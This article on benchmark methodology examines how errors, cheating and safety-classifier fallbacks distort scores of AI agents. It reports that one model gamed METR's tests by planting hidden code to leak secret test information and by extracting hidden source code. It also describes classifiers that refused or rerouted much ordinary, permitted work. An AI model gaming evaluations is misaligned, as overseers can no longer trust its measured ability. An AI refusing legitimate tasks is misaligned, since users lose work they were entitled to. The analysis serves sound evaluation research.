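Running out of memory can be the tester's fault or the agent's. If a container is killed for a momentary spike, the failure is weak evidence against the agent. But if the limit is generous and published, an agent that exceeds it has chosen an unsuitable method, and *Accelerate Bench* is right to count that as a failure. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container is killed. The gap should be wide enough to absorb spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels agree within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount was suitable on both counts.

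Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less of it. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 of its problems, with ten runs of each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the agents' setups matched. That threshold is a judgement from experiments mostly on its own models, and it did not rigorously test others. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, but did not measure the effect.

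### Different rules within one index

Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. Under its methodology as of November 2026, it generally retries API failures automatically, up to 30 times. Staff review every question that fails all 30 attempts, and the company does not publish results that persistent API failures have damaged. It makes an exception when every available API for a proprietary model blocks a question. The error may then lower the model's score, though Artificial Analysis says the effect is not material. This exception is sensible because a user of the model would run into the same block.

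Some evaluations in the index are stricter. AutomationBench-AA asks agents to complete 657 workflows in simulated business software, with one run each, and a task that ends in an error scores zero. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks about long professional documents, with five attempts at each, and the total is always divided by 500. An attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, is missing, or involves a document that the model's service could not accept. On FrontierCode 2.0, an agent that reaches the time limit is graded on the code as it stands at that point.

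Benchmarks also differ in how they treat grader failures. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts a run as a failure for the agent if the grader exceeds its time limit. On GDP.pdf, where a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, Artificial Analysis accepts a grading only if it includes a verdict on every criterion. The difference is defensible because an agent's program can make an automated test hang, while a missing verdict is usually caused by the grading model.

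Counting errors as zeros over a fixed denominator is easy to check and gives nobody a reason to discard runs that would lower the score. However, a good model gets a low score if its provider is unreliable. This matters most for models with openly available weights, which several companies may host, because one host's outages count against a model that works well elsewhere. The effect on the index is limited. If a tenth of a model's AutomationBench-AA tasks ended in errors, the model would lose at most 10 points on that evaluation and, at a weight of 5 percent, at most half a point on the index.

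### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Rule-breaking runs can change a result far more than crashes, partly because they tend to look like successes. In the flight-delay experiment, rule-breaking runs had the seven highest scores. In a more extreme case, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different results from the same runs.

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the agent itself may be much faster or slower. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation estimates the human time for each task, mostly by paying skilled people to do it, and launches six runs of the agent per task. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. With *t* for the human time, such a curve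 has the form

$$\text{probability of success}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h* the probability is exactly one half.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs than in those of any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

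METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. These choices correspond to *s*/*n*, *s*/(*n* − *a*) and (*s* + *a*)/*n*, but the time-horizon curve converts a difference in success rates into a 24-fold difference in hours.

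METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, partly because its test suite has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts made this worse by leaving METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

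The curve then has to be extrapolated from shorter tasks, so a small change in its slope, β, can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose an agent solves 80 percent of four-hour tasks and has no results on longer ones. The formula gives a horizon of 16 hours if β is 1 and 64 hours if β is 0.5.

The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest interval and the clearest meaning, since only valid solutions count as successes. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because an agent that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been closed, or overestimate it if METR failed to detect some cheating. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and task instructions may affect how often models cheat. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

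The choice mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the earlier OpenAI model. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. That is a large drop for under 4 percent of the runs, but the lower estimate is still well within the measurement's 95 percent interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

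METR also looked for faulty tasks by reviewing some of the runs that an earlier version of this model had failed. Removing seven problem tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased, because reviewing only failed runs finds tasks that are unfairly hard but misses tasks that models pass undeservedly. Removing the same tasks raised the older GPT-5's horizon by a similar proportion, 28 percent, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

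A tester who finds a loophole should likewise close it and rerun the task for every agent, including those that never used it. Rerunning only the agent that cheated would give it fresh attempts while the others kept their first results.

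## Finding out which model did the work

A published result can name the wrong model even if the run finished normally and followed every rule. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with safety filters that redirect some requests to a less capable model. An agent may send hundreds of requests in one run, so the requested model can start a task and another model can finish it. A tester who records only the requested model will credit it with all of the work.

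Anthropic has documented its system in the most detail. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same trained weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has extra safeguards. These are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests on topics such as cyberattacks or dangerous biology. They also detect distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competitor.

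### From a flagged request to another model's answer

For a tester who uses the API, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the following sequence.

1. The harness sends the conversation so far, and the classifiers check it. An Anthropic help page adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A file in the task's own environment can therefore trigger a classifier even if the tester's prompt is harmless.

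2. If a classifier flags the request, the API returns a refusal. This is a normal response with the success code HTTP 200, not an error, so monitoring that counts errors will miss it. It usually gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal can also arrive after the model has begun to answer.

3. If the tester has enabled fallback, the API runs the same request on another model and returns that model's answer. The tester can list up to three models to try in order or accept Anthropic's default choice for the category. Some categories have no default fallback, so the refusal stands. It also stands if the fallback model is overloaded.

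4. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the fallback model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It is not guaranteed, so the named model may return partway through a run.

When the fallback model takes over an unfinished task, it has access to the conversation and any changes the agent has already made to the files, but not to Fable 5.1's stored reasoning, which the API removes. A success on that task therefore reflects the work of both models, and the fallback model might have done better or worse alone.

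Two models can also work on one task at the same time when an agent delegates parts of it to sub-agents, each with its own conversation. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that only the sub-agent that receives a refusal switches models, while the others stay on Fable 5.

Fallback is off by default in the API, so a harness has to enable it in every request. If the harness's retry code omits the setting, one request can get an answer and the next a refusal. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for its evaluation harness, Inspect, says that Inspect ignores the setting in batch mode and on the cloud platforms Bedrock, Vertex and Azure. The same agent can therefore get a blended score on one platform and a score that includes many refusals on another.

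Automatic switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, including its coding agent, Claude Code, according to a company list quoted by Constellation Research. The user sees a notice, and the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. In some interfaces, according to the system card, nobody can turn automatic switching off, and the software records each switch as a session event. A person watching would probably notice the change, but a tester running hundreds of tasks unattended has to check the log for it.

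The fallback model can also change. In June 2026, Fable 5 could fall back only to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* page now also lists Opus 5, so two tests of "Fable 5 with fallback" a few months apart may involve different models. The page also lists fallback models for Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, so testers of those models need to make the same checks.

### Weaker answers without notice

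Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that, without notice to the user, weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the original system-card passage, which Anthropic later replaced. Rather than pass these requests to another model, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

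Researchers and developers objected within hours. On 10 June, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had apologised and would make the safeguard visible. On 11 June, the company revised the system card to say that flagged requests would fall back to an Opus model.

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find out what triggers it, according to a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly and interrupt fewer harmless ones. Anthropic expected more false alarms after making the safeguard visible.

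The visible version is still much better for benchmark results, because a tester can count the tasks that fell back and calculate how much they could have changed the score. With the hidden version, the response would have correctly named Fable 5, and a tester could have noticed only an unexplained low score. The estimate of 0.03 percent describes Anthropic's overall traffic, so it is a poor guide to a benchmark made up of machine-learning tasks. Results on such tasks from the first days may not be comparable with later ones.

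Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from this case that AI companies should take guaranteeing how they run a model as seriously as specifying how it should behave. Such a guarantee would help testers, who cannot reconstruct a change that the provider doesn't record.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI used a similar system for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic but acknowledged that the monitors could mistake legitimate work for an attack.

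API request logs showed which model had responded. When OpenAI published the page, only a test version of its command-line program notified users of rerouting, but the company promised to add notices to its other programs within days. Some of the checks also applied to whole accounts, so running a security benchmark might have caused a later, unrelated benchmark to be rerouted as well. OpenAI planned to change this by judging most requests individually.

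OpenAI can also block requests without rerouting them. On another page about its API safeguards, it says it may temporarily revoke access to certain models after suspicious cybersecurity activity. Requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. A harness may treat this error as a server fault and retry or exclude the run, but the error should count as a refusal.

### Which log fields reveal a switch

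Anthropic's API records a switch in several places, but some of them can miss one.

| Field | What it shows | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | "refusal" means that no model completed the answer | Looks normal after a successful fallback |
| `model` | The model that produced the returned message | In a streamed response, the opening event can name the requested model even if another finishes the answer |
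| `fallback` block in `content` | The point at which one model took over from another | Absent when sticky routing sends the request straight to the fallback model |
| `usage.iterations` | Every attempt, with a `fallback_message` entry if a fallback model ran | Needs `stop_reason` as well, because the fallback model may also have refused |

Bricken and colleagues recommend `usage.iterations` as the reliable way to check which model produced each response. This check is especially important for agents because sticky routing keeps later requests on the fallback model after a switch. If a run switches at its tenth request and then makes ninety more, only the tenth response may have a `fallback` block. A tester who counts blocks would then find one request handled by the fallback model instead of ninety-one.

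Inspect collects this information. `ModelOutput.fallback` gives the requested and responding models for a single response, and `EvalSample.model_fallbacks` totals the switches over a whole run, including those by sub-agents and graders. If the grader is also a Claude model, the tester has to separate its switches from the agent's, because a fallback in the grader doesn't mean that another model helped the agent solve the task.

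Unless fallback is enabled, a refusal usually ends the agent's work, and Inspect grades whatever the agent has done so far. UK AISI warns that such a run typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option records the run as an error instead.

### Sessions, tasks and output tokens

Published fallback rates for the Fable models range from under 5 percent to almost 75 percent, partly because they count different things.

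| Model and setting | Fallback rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, early use | Under 5% | Sessions |
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | Runs |
| Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 4% | Output tokens |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 74.4% | Tasks |

Anthropic gave the rate for sessions when it launched Fable 5 and the rate for runs in its system card. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the share of output tokens across its whole index. The SRE Bench rate comes from *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page by Vals AI, which tests models.

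A fallback model can write a small share of the tokens and still work on many of the tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with outputs of equal length, and a fallback model writes the last fifth of the output on 20 of them. The fallback model has written 4 percent of the tokens but worked on 20 percent of the tasks, so counting the tasks it worked on as failures could lower the score by up to 20 percentage points. If it had written the same share of the tokens by producing all the output on four tasks, the score could fall by up to 4 points.

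Long tasks also give the classifiers more chances to flag something. If each request had an independent 2 percent chance of triggering a classifier, 18 percent of ten-request tasks and 87 percent of hundred-request tasks would contain a flag. This calculation is only an illustration, because real flags depend heavily on the topic, but it shows why the flag rate in everyday sessions is a poor guide to the rate in an agent benchmark.

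The grader gives one result per run, so a reader needs to know what share of runs had a fallback. Some testers call each run a "task". Vals AI, for example, reports 267 "tasks" on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the benchmark has only 89 unique tasks, according to Anthropic's system card. Since 267 is 3 × 89, Vals AI probably ran each task three times. Its 23 fallback cases could therefore come from as few as eight different tasks.

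### Three scores and one unknown

Let *f* be the share of tasks with a flagged request, *q* the named model's success rate on the other tasks, and *r* the success rate on flagged tasks after a fallback model takes over. Let *x* be the success rate that the named model would have had on the flagged tasks if no filter had stopped it. The model's unfiltered ability on the benchmark is then

$$(1-f)\,q+f\,x$$

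The tester can measure *f*, *q* and *r*, but not *x*. The blended score uses *r* in place of *x*, and the refusals-as-failures score uses zero. The untouched-task score leaves out the flagged tasks, which gives the same result as assuming *x* equals *q*.

| Score | Formula | Score minus unfiltered ability |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | $(1-f)q+fr$ | $f(r-x)$ |
| Refusals-as-failures | $(1-f)q$ | $-fx$ |
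| Untouched-task | $q$ | $f(q-x)$ |

The blended score understates the named model's ability if that model alone would have solved more of the flagged tasks than were solved with the fallback model's help. This is likely when the fallback model is much weaker. The score overstates the named model's ability if the handover helped, which could happen if the fallback model tried a new approach to a task on which the named model was stuck, or was better at that kind of work. Opus 5 is generally not far behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5.1 at 66 on its index, and Opus 5 did better on presentation in one test of office work.

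Anthropic could check the direction of the error for Fable 5 because it had the unfiltered model, Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 with fallback scored 84.3, so blending understated the model's ability by 3.7 points. Dividing that gap by the 20.9 percent of runs that fell back suggests that *r* was about 18 points below *x*. This estimate comes from two separate sets of runs and assumes that the two versions did equally well on the runs that didn't fall back.

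Apart from luck in the runs, the refusals-as-failures score cannot exceed the model's unfiltered ability. It better describes what a user without fallback would get. The untouched-task score is too high if the flagged tasks are harder for the named model than the others, and too low if they are easier. Without access to an unfiltered version, the tester can only place the model's unfiltered ability between (1 − *f*)*q* and (1 − *f*)*q* + *f*, the same kind of range as for missing runs.

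### Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench

Vals AI published enough about its September test to work out all of these figures except *x*. It ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, so up to three models contributed to each blended score. In the table, the first three rows come from Vals AI and the last three are calculated from them.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
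| Tasks with fallback | 195 of 262 (74.4%) | 23 of 267 (8.6%) |
| Blended score | 22.90% | 85.02% |
| Refusals-as-failures score | 10.69% | 79.03% |
| Untouched-task score | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
| Success on fallback tasks | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |
| Possible unfiltered ability | 10.7–85.1% | 79.0–87.6% |

On SRE Bench, 22.90 percent of 262 tasks is 60 successes and 10.69 percent is 28. The other 32 successes must have come from the 195 tasks with fallback. Without its filter, Fable 5.1 would have scored 28 of 262 if it had failed all 195 of those tasks, and 223 of 262 if it had solved them all.

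The blended 22.90 percent is therefore an unreliable measure of Fable 5.1's own ability on SRE Bench. It would match the model's own score if the unfiltered model solved 16.4 percent of the flagged tasks. If the model solved 5 percent of them, its score would be 14.4 percent, 8.5 points below the blended score. If it solved them as often as the untouched tasks, its score would be 41.8 percent, almost 19 points above the blended score.

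The gap between the success rates of 41.8 and 16.4 percent may partly reflect differences between the tasks, so it doesn't establish that the Opus models are much worse at this work. The flagged tasks were not a random sample. They may be longer or harder, or need techniques that resemble an attack, and Fable 5.1 might also have struggled with them. A tester could learn more by running the Opus models alone on all 262 tasks. If they also did much worse on the 195 flagged tasks than on the other 67, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, so the tester would have to check those runs for refusals too.

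The score on untouched tasks is also imprecise because it comes from only 67 tasks. Its 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 31 to 54 percent, and that doesn't account for how the classifiers selected those tasks.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback affected far fewer runs, and the possible range for unfiltered ability is less than 9 points wide. By any of the three scores, Fable 5.1 solves roughly four-fifths or more of the benchmark. However, the blended score and the score that counts refusals as failures are 6 points apart, so a close ranking could depend on which one is used.

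An average over many benchmarks can hide a large effect on one of them. Counting fallback tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Vals Index, the company's combined measure, only slightly, from 67.87 to 66.85 percent. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, the same change lowered the score from 6.67 to 5.83 percent, removing about an eighth of the model's successes.

Vals AI's results table ranks Fable 5.1 tenth of 37 models on SRE Bench, based on the blended score. To interpret that rank, a reader would also need to know how many tasks the other 36 models handed over or refused.

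## How testers scored Claude Fable 5 when it refused or handed over tasks

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's safety filters intervened so often on some benchmarks that testers had to decide how to score the affected tasks. Fable 5 ranked anywhere from first to 94th that month, depending on the benchmark and the scoring rule. Its fallback model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, was one of the strongest models available, so handing tasks over to it often lowered the two models' combined score only slightly.

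### First place with help from Opus 4.8

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release, in cooperation with Anthropic, and credited it with the tasks that Opus 4.8 solved in its place (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index and took first place, nearly 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. About 8 percent of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. The rate was 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and 2 percent on the professional tasks of GDPval-AA, where Fable 5 also came first.

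If flagged tasks counted as failures, these first places would depend on how many of those tasks Opus 4.8 had solved. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53 percent, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. It would lose that lead only if Opus 4.8 had solved more than about 78 percent of the flagged questions. Opus 4.8 solved fewer than half of the questions overall, so Fable 5 would probably keep its lead.

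Fable 5's lead on the whole index is less secure. Opus 4.8 on its own came second, 3.5 points behind, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. If flagged tasks carried the same weight as the others and counted as failures for Fable 5, it would lose first place as long as Opus 4.8 had solved more than about 44 percent of them. Some of the flagged tasks came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models score above 90 percent.

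### Second place or 94th on the same questions

Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). It then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares the two sets. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's Vals Index score only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved it from second place to 94th.

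The two GPQA scores also limit what the unpublished figures can be. Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 37.6 percent of the questions, because it got that share of the full test right. It answered at most 44.4 percent, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.56 percent correctly itself. Fable 5 was therefore right on between 89 and 100 percent of the questions not passed to Opus 4.8. Its 94th place reflects how often a user without fallback would have got an answer, and doesn't measure how much science the model knows.

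The index hardly moved because GPQA must make up less than 1 percent of it. At 1 percent, the 37.6-point loss on GPQA would have lowered the index by 0.38 points, more than the whole observed drop. Vals AI named Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the other benchmarks that fallback mainly affected. It ranked Fable 5 first on all three, with Opus 4.8's fallback responses included.

### Two figures for the handed-over tasks

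*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long professional jobs, such as laying out a circuit board or processing a company's financial filing. The paper reports that Fable 5 in Claude Code fully completed 22.0 percent of 152 public tasks, compared with 24.0 percent for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

The evaluators could tell from Claude Code's logs which tasks had switched to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on handed-over tasks was 17.6 percent. These two rates average 22.0 percent only if about 15 percent of the tasks were handed over. But the article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, which would make the average 21.0 percent.

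Converting the percentages into whole tasks supports the larger figure for the handed-over share. If there were 101 untouched tasks, Fable 5 passed 23 of them (22.8 percent), and the article's figures of 23.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8 on the same tasks would be 24 and 16 passes. The other 51 tasks would be 34 percent of the benchmark, and nine successes among them would give 17.6 percent. If the handed-over share were near 15 percent, or 21 to 26 tasks, no whole number of successes would give 17.6 percent.

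The 23 and 9 successes in this reconstruction add up to 21.1 percent of 152, not the published 22.0 percent. Repeated runs may explain the difference. Fable 5's published rate of 20.9 percent on one group of 55 tasks corresponds to 11.5 successes, so the published total seems to average more than one run of some tasks. The discrepancy remains unresolved because the paper's main results are not split by fallback, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which ranks 15 systems on a revised set of 122 tasks, does not include Fable 5.

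If handovers counted as failures, Fable 5's score would depend on how many tasks it handed over. It would score about 19 percent if it handed over 15 percent of the tasks, and about 15 percent if it handed over a third. Among the 15 pairings of harness and model in the paper's main comparison, it would drop from third place to sixth in the first case and to tenth, behind Opus 4.8, in the second.

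The untouched tasks seem to be of ordinary difficulty, because the other agents scored about the same on them as on the whole benchmark. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the untouched tasks and 24.0 percent of the whole benchmark, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent of both. This makes 22.8 percent a reasonable estimate of what Fable 5 would have scored without its filters. With about 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points, so the one-point gap to GPT-5.5 is no evidence that either model is better.

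The table compares three of the June results. Asterisks mark values calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Handed over | Blended | Refusals as failures | Untouched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | 9% | 53% | 44–53%* | 48–58%* |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | 38–44%* | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89–100%* |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 15% or 34%* | 22.0% | 19% or 15%* | 22.8% |

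### Testers who left tasks out

Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 only on the 917 scenarios that both models completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it excluded another 26 scenarios that Opus 4.8 completed and Fable 5 refused.

Excluding the same tasks for both models is fairer than excluding them only for the model that refused. But when two models are this close, even a refusal rate of 3 percent can change which one ranks first. If Fable 5 gets zero for each of the 26 scenarios it refused, its average over all 943 is 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead by 1.7 points, provided it did about as well on those 26 as on the rest.

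According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users of the model to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The foundation keeps some of its reasoning puzzles private and requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain its data. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Fable 5's absence from the foundation's leaderboard in June therefore doesn't indicate a poor result.

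### All 200 tasks refused, but first place?

ProgramBench tests whether agents can reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form, a skill that is also useful for finding security holes. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* says that Fable 5 refused every task and scored zero, but still topped the ranking.

The refusals are plausible, since a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100 percent fallback rate for ProgramBench. The first-place ranking is unconfirmed. Machine Heart, a secondary source, gives no score that would explain it. A model with no successes can rank first only if no other model has any, or if the ranking counts something else, such as answers from the fallback model.

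If the ranking did count those answers, Fable 5's score was a score for Opus 4.8. With every task handed over, Fable 5 scores zero if refusals count as failures, and there are no tasks it handled alone to average. Its score without the filter could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

### The July re-release

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and brought it back in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks of professional work, tested both releases. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the June results on APEX-SWE, the software engineering benchmark, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares them with the July results. APEX-SWE has two categories, Integration (building and connecting systems) and Observability (diagnosing faults from logs and other records of a running system). APEX-Agents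 covers corporate law, investment banking and consulting.

| pass@1 | June release | July release | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The APEX-SWE score is the average of its two categories, so Observability accounts for 9.7 of the 10.7 points lost. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Mercor gave the June score a margin of ±6.2 points. If that is a 95 percent margin and the July score has a similar one, chance would produce a gap of more than 8.8 points only about one time in 20.

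Fallbacks could also explain the drop without any change to either model. Mercor says the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends the blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. In June, Opus 4.8 scored about 44 percent on Observability, 26 points below Fable 5, so a mixture of the two models' work could produce any score between 44 and 70 percent. If Opus 4.8 did as well on handed-over tasks as it does alone, a score of 50.3 percent would mean it did about three-quarters of the Observability work. The same calculation gives about 14 percent for Integration. The real shares could be lower if taking over an unfinished task is harder than starting one. Mercor's comparison does not include a fallback rate, which would test this explanation.

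The steady APEX-Agents result is evidence against a general decline, because a weaker model would probably have scored lower there too. Mercor counts 246 of 480 tasks solved in June and 243 in July. The June count is about 51 percent of the tasks, well above the pass@1 of 43.6 percent, because it includes every task the agent solved in at least one of four runs.

Mercor has published two different results for the June release on APEX-Agents. In June it reported a pass@1 of 45.0 percent with an average of 924,000 tokens, but its July comparison lists 43.6 percent and 1.37 million tokens for the same release. Mercor seems to have measured the release again or under different settings. The two results differ by more than the change Mercor reports for July.

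Later in July, Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* put Anthropic's newer Opus 5 second on APEX-SWE with 54.7 percent, a tenth of a point behind Fable 5, which remained first. That difference is far too small to rank the models, and an unknown part of Fable 5's score came from Opus 4.8.

Scoring every fallback as zero can cause a much larger drop from the same kind of change. Suppose a model averages 80 percent on a set of debugging tasks, and a new classifier then lets only a quarter of the tasks reach the model. The score falls to about 20 percent, although the model is as good at debugging as before.

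Fable 5's lead over its fallback model, Opus 4.8, is easier to interpret on two other tests. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of freelance projects to at least a human standard, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports scores of 29.1 percent for Fable 5 and 25.0 percent for Opus 4.8 on that benchmark, which tests advanced software engineering.

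If Opus 4.8, the fallback model, did some of the work in these tests, it would normally have pulled Fable 5's score towards its own. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore hard to attribute to the fallback. A lead over other models needs more careful interpretation, and can also depend on how success is defined. The 29.1 percent on Senior SWE-Bench includes a judgement of code quality and design, but GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 by 56.8 to 46.5 percent on the benchmark's basic measure.

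### Refusals in the middle of an analysis

Treating every refusal as a task the model never attempted can be inaccurate. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, ran 10,552 trajectories (recorded runs) with the later Fable 5.1 on the day of its release in September. On its biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests the classifier reacted to the prompt. On its other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. Among these later refusals, the median run had produced about 1,900 output tokens and executed four commands before the refusal.

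LatchBio suspects that the raw data often triggered these refusals. In 40 percent of the runs that ended mid-analysis, the agent had opened a file in a format commonly used for measurements of individual cells. Refusals may therefore depend on which files the agent opens as well as on the task, so two runs of the same task could end differently. The runs without a refusal would then over-represent approaches that avoid the files that trigger refusals.

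The harness also made a large difference to the refusal rate. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8 percent in Claude Code, and it refused more often in Pi on every benchmark that LatchBio tested. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity, so a tester cannot correct for the harness by assuming that one always causes more refusals.

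Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. LatchBio reports that Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity, and never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. It refused all of the long-horizon tasks. On TxBench-PP, a therapeutics benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Even if all seven answers were correct, the Wilson interval for its success rate would be about 65 to 100 percent, without accounting for how the filter selected those tasks.

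LatchBio therefore found it hard to compare the abilities of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with numbers and described examples instead. In one, several programs disagreed about which stretches of DNA were missing from a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only the deletions that at least two programs had found, while Opus 5 accepted them all and greatly overcounted. LatchBio chose these examples to show improvement, so they are evidence that Fable 5.1 can reason better on some tasks, but not of how often it does.

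### Scoring the service or the model

When testers scored Fable 5 differently, it was often because some wanted to know what a customer would get and others wanted to know what the named model could do.

The case for scoring the service, classifiers included, is that only a small group can use Fable 5 without them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the classifiers would describe a version the public cannot use. A laboratory choosing an agent to analyse patient data, for example, gains nothing from a capability that the classifiers will block. By this reasoning, refusals and handovers should count towards the score, just as slow servers or a small memory limit would.

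Customers do not all receive the same service, so more than one score can describe what they get. In June, a customer putting the GPQA questions to Fable 5 would have got about 93 percent right with fallback enabled and about 56 percent at the API's default setting. Such a score can also go out of date without a new model, as the July classifier showed, so it should be reported with its date and settings.

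A blended score can also hide a cheaper option. Tessl lists Fable 5 at twice Opus 4.8's price per token, so a customer whose tasks would mostly end up with Opus 4.8 may do better to buy Opus 4.8 directly. Comparing Fable 5 only with GPT-5.5 would not show this, so testers who publish a blended score should also run the fallback model alone.

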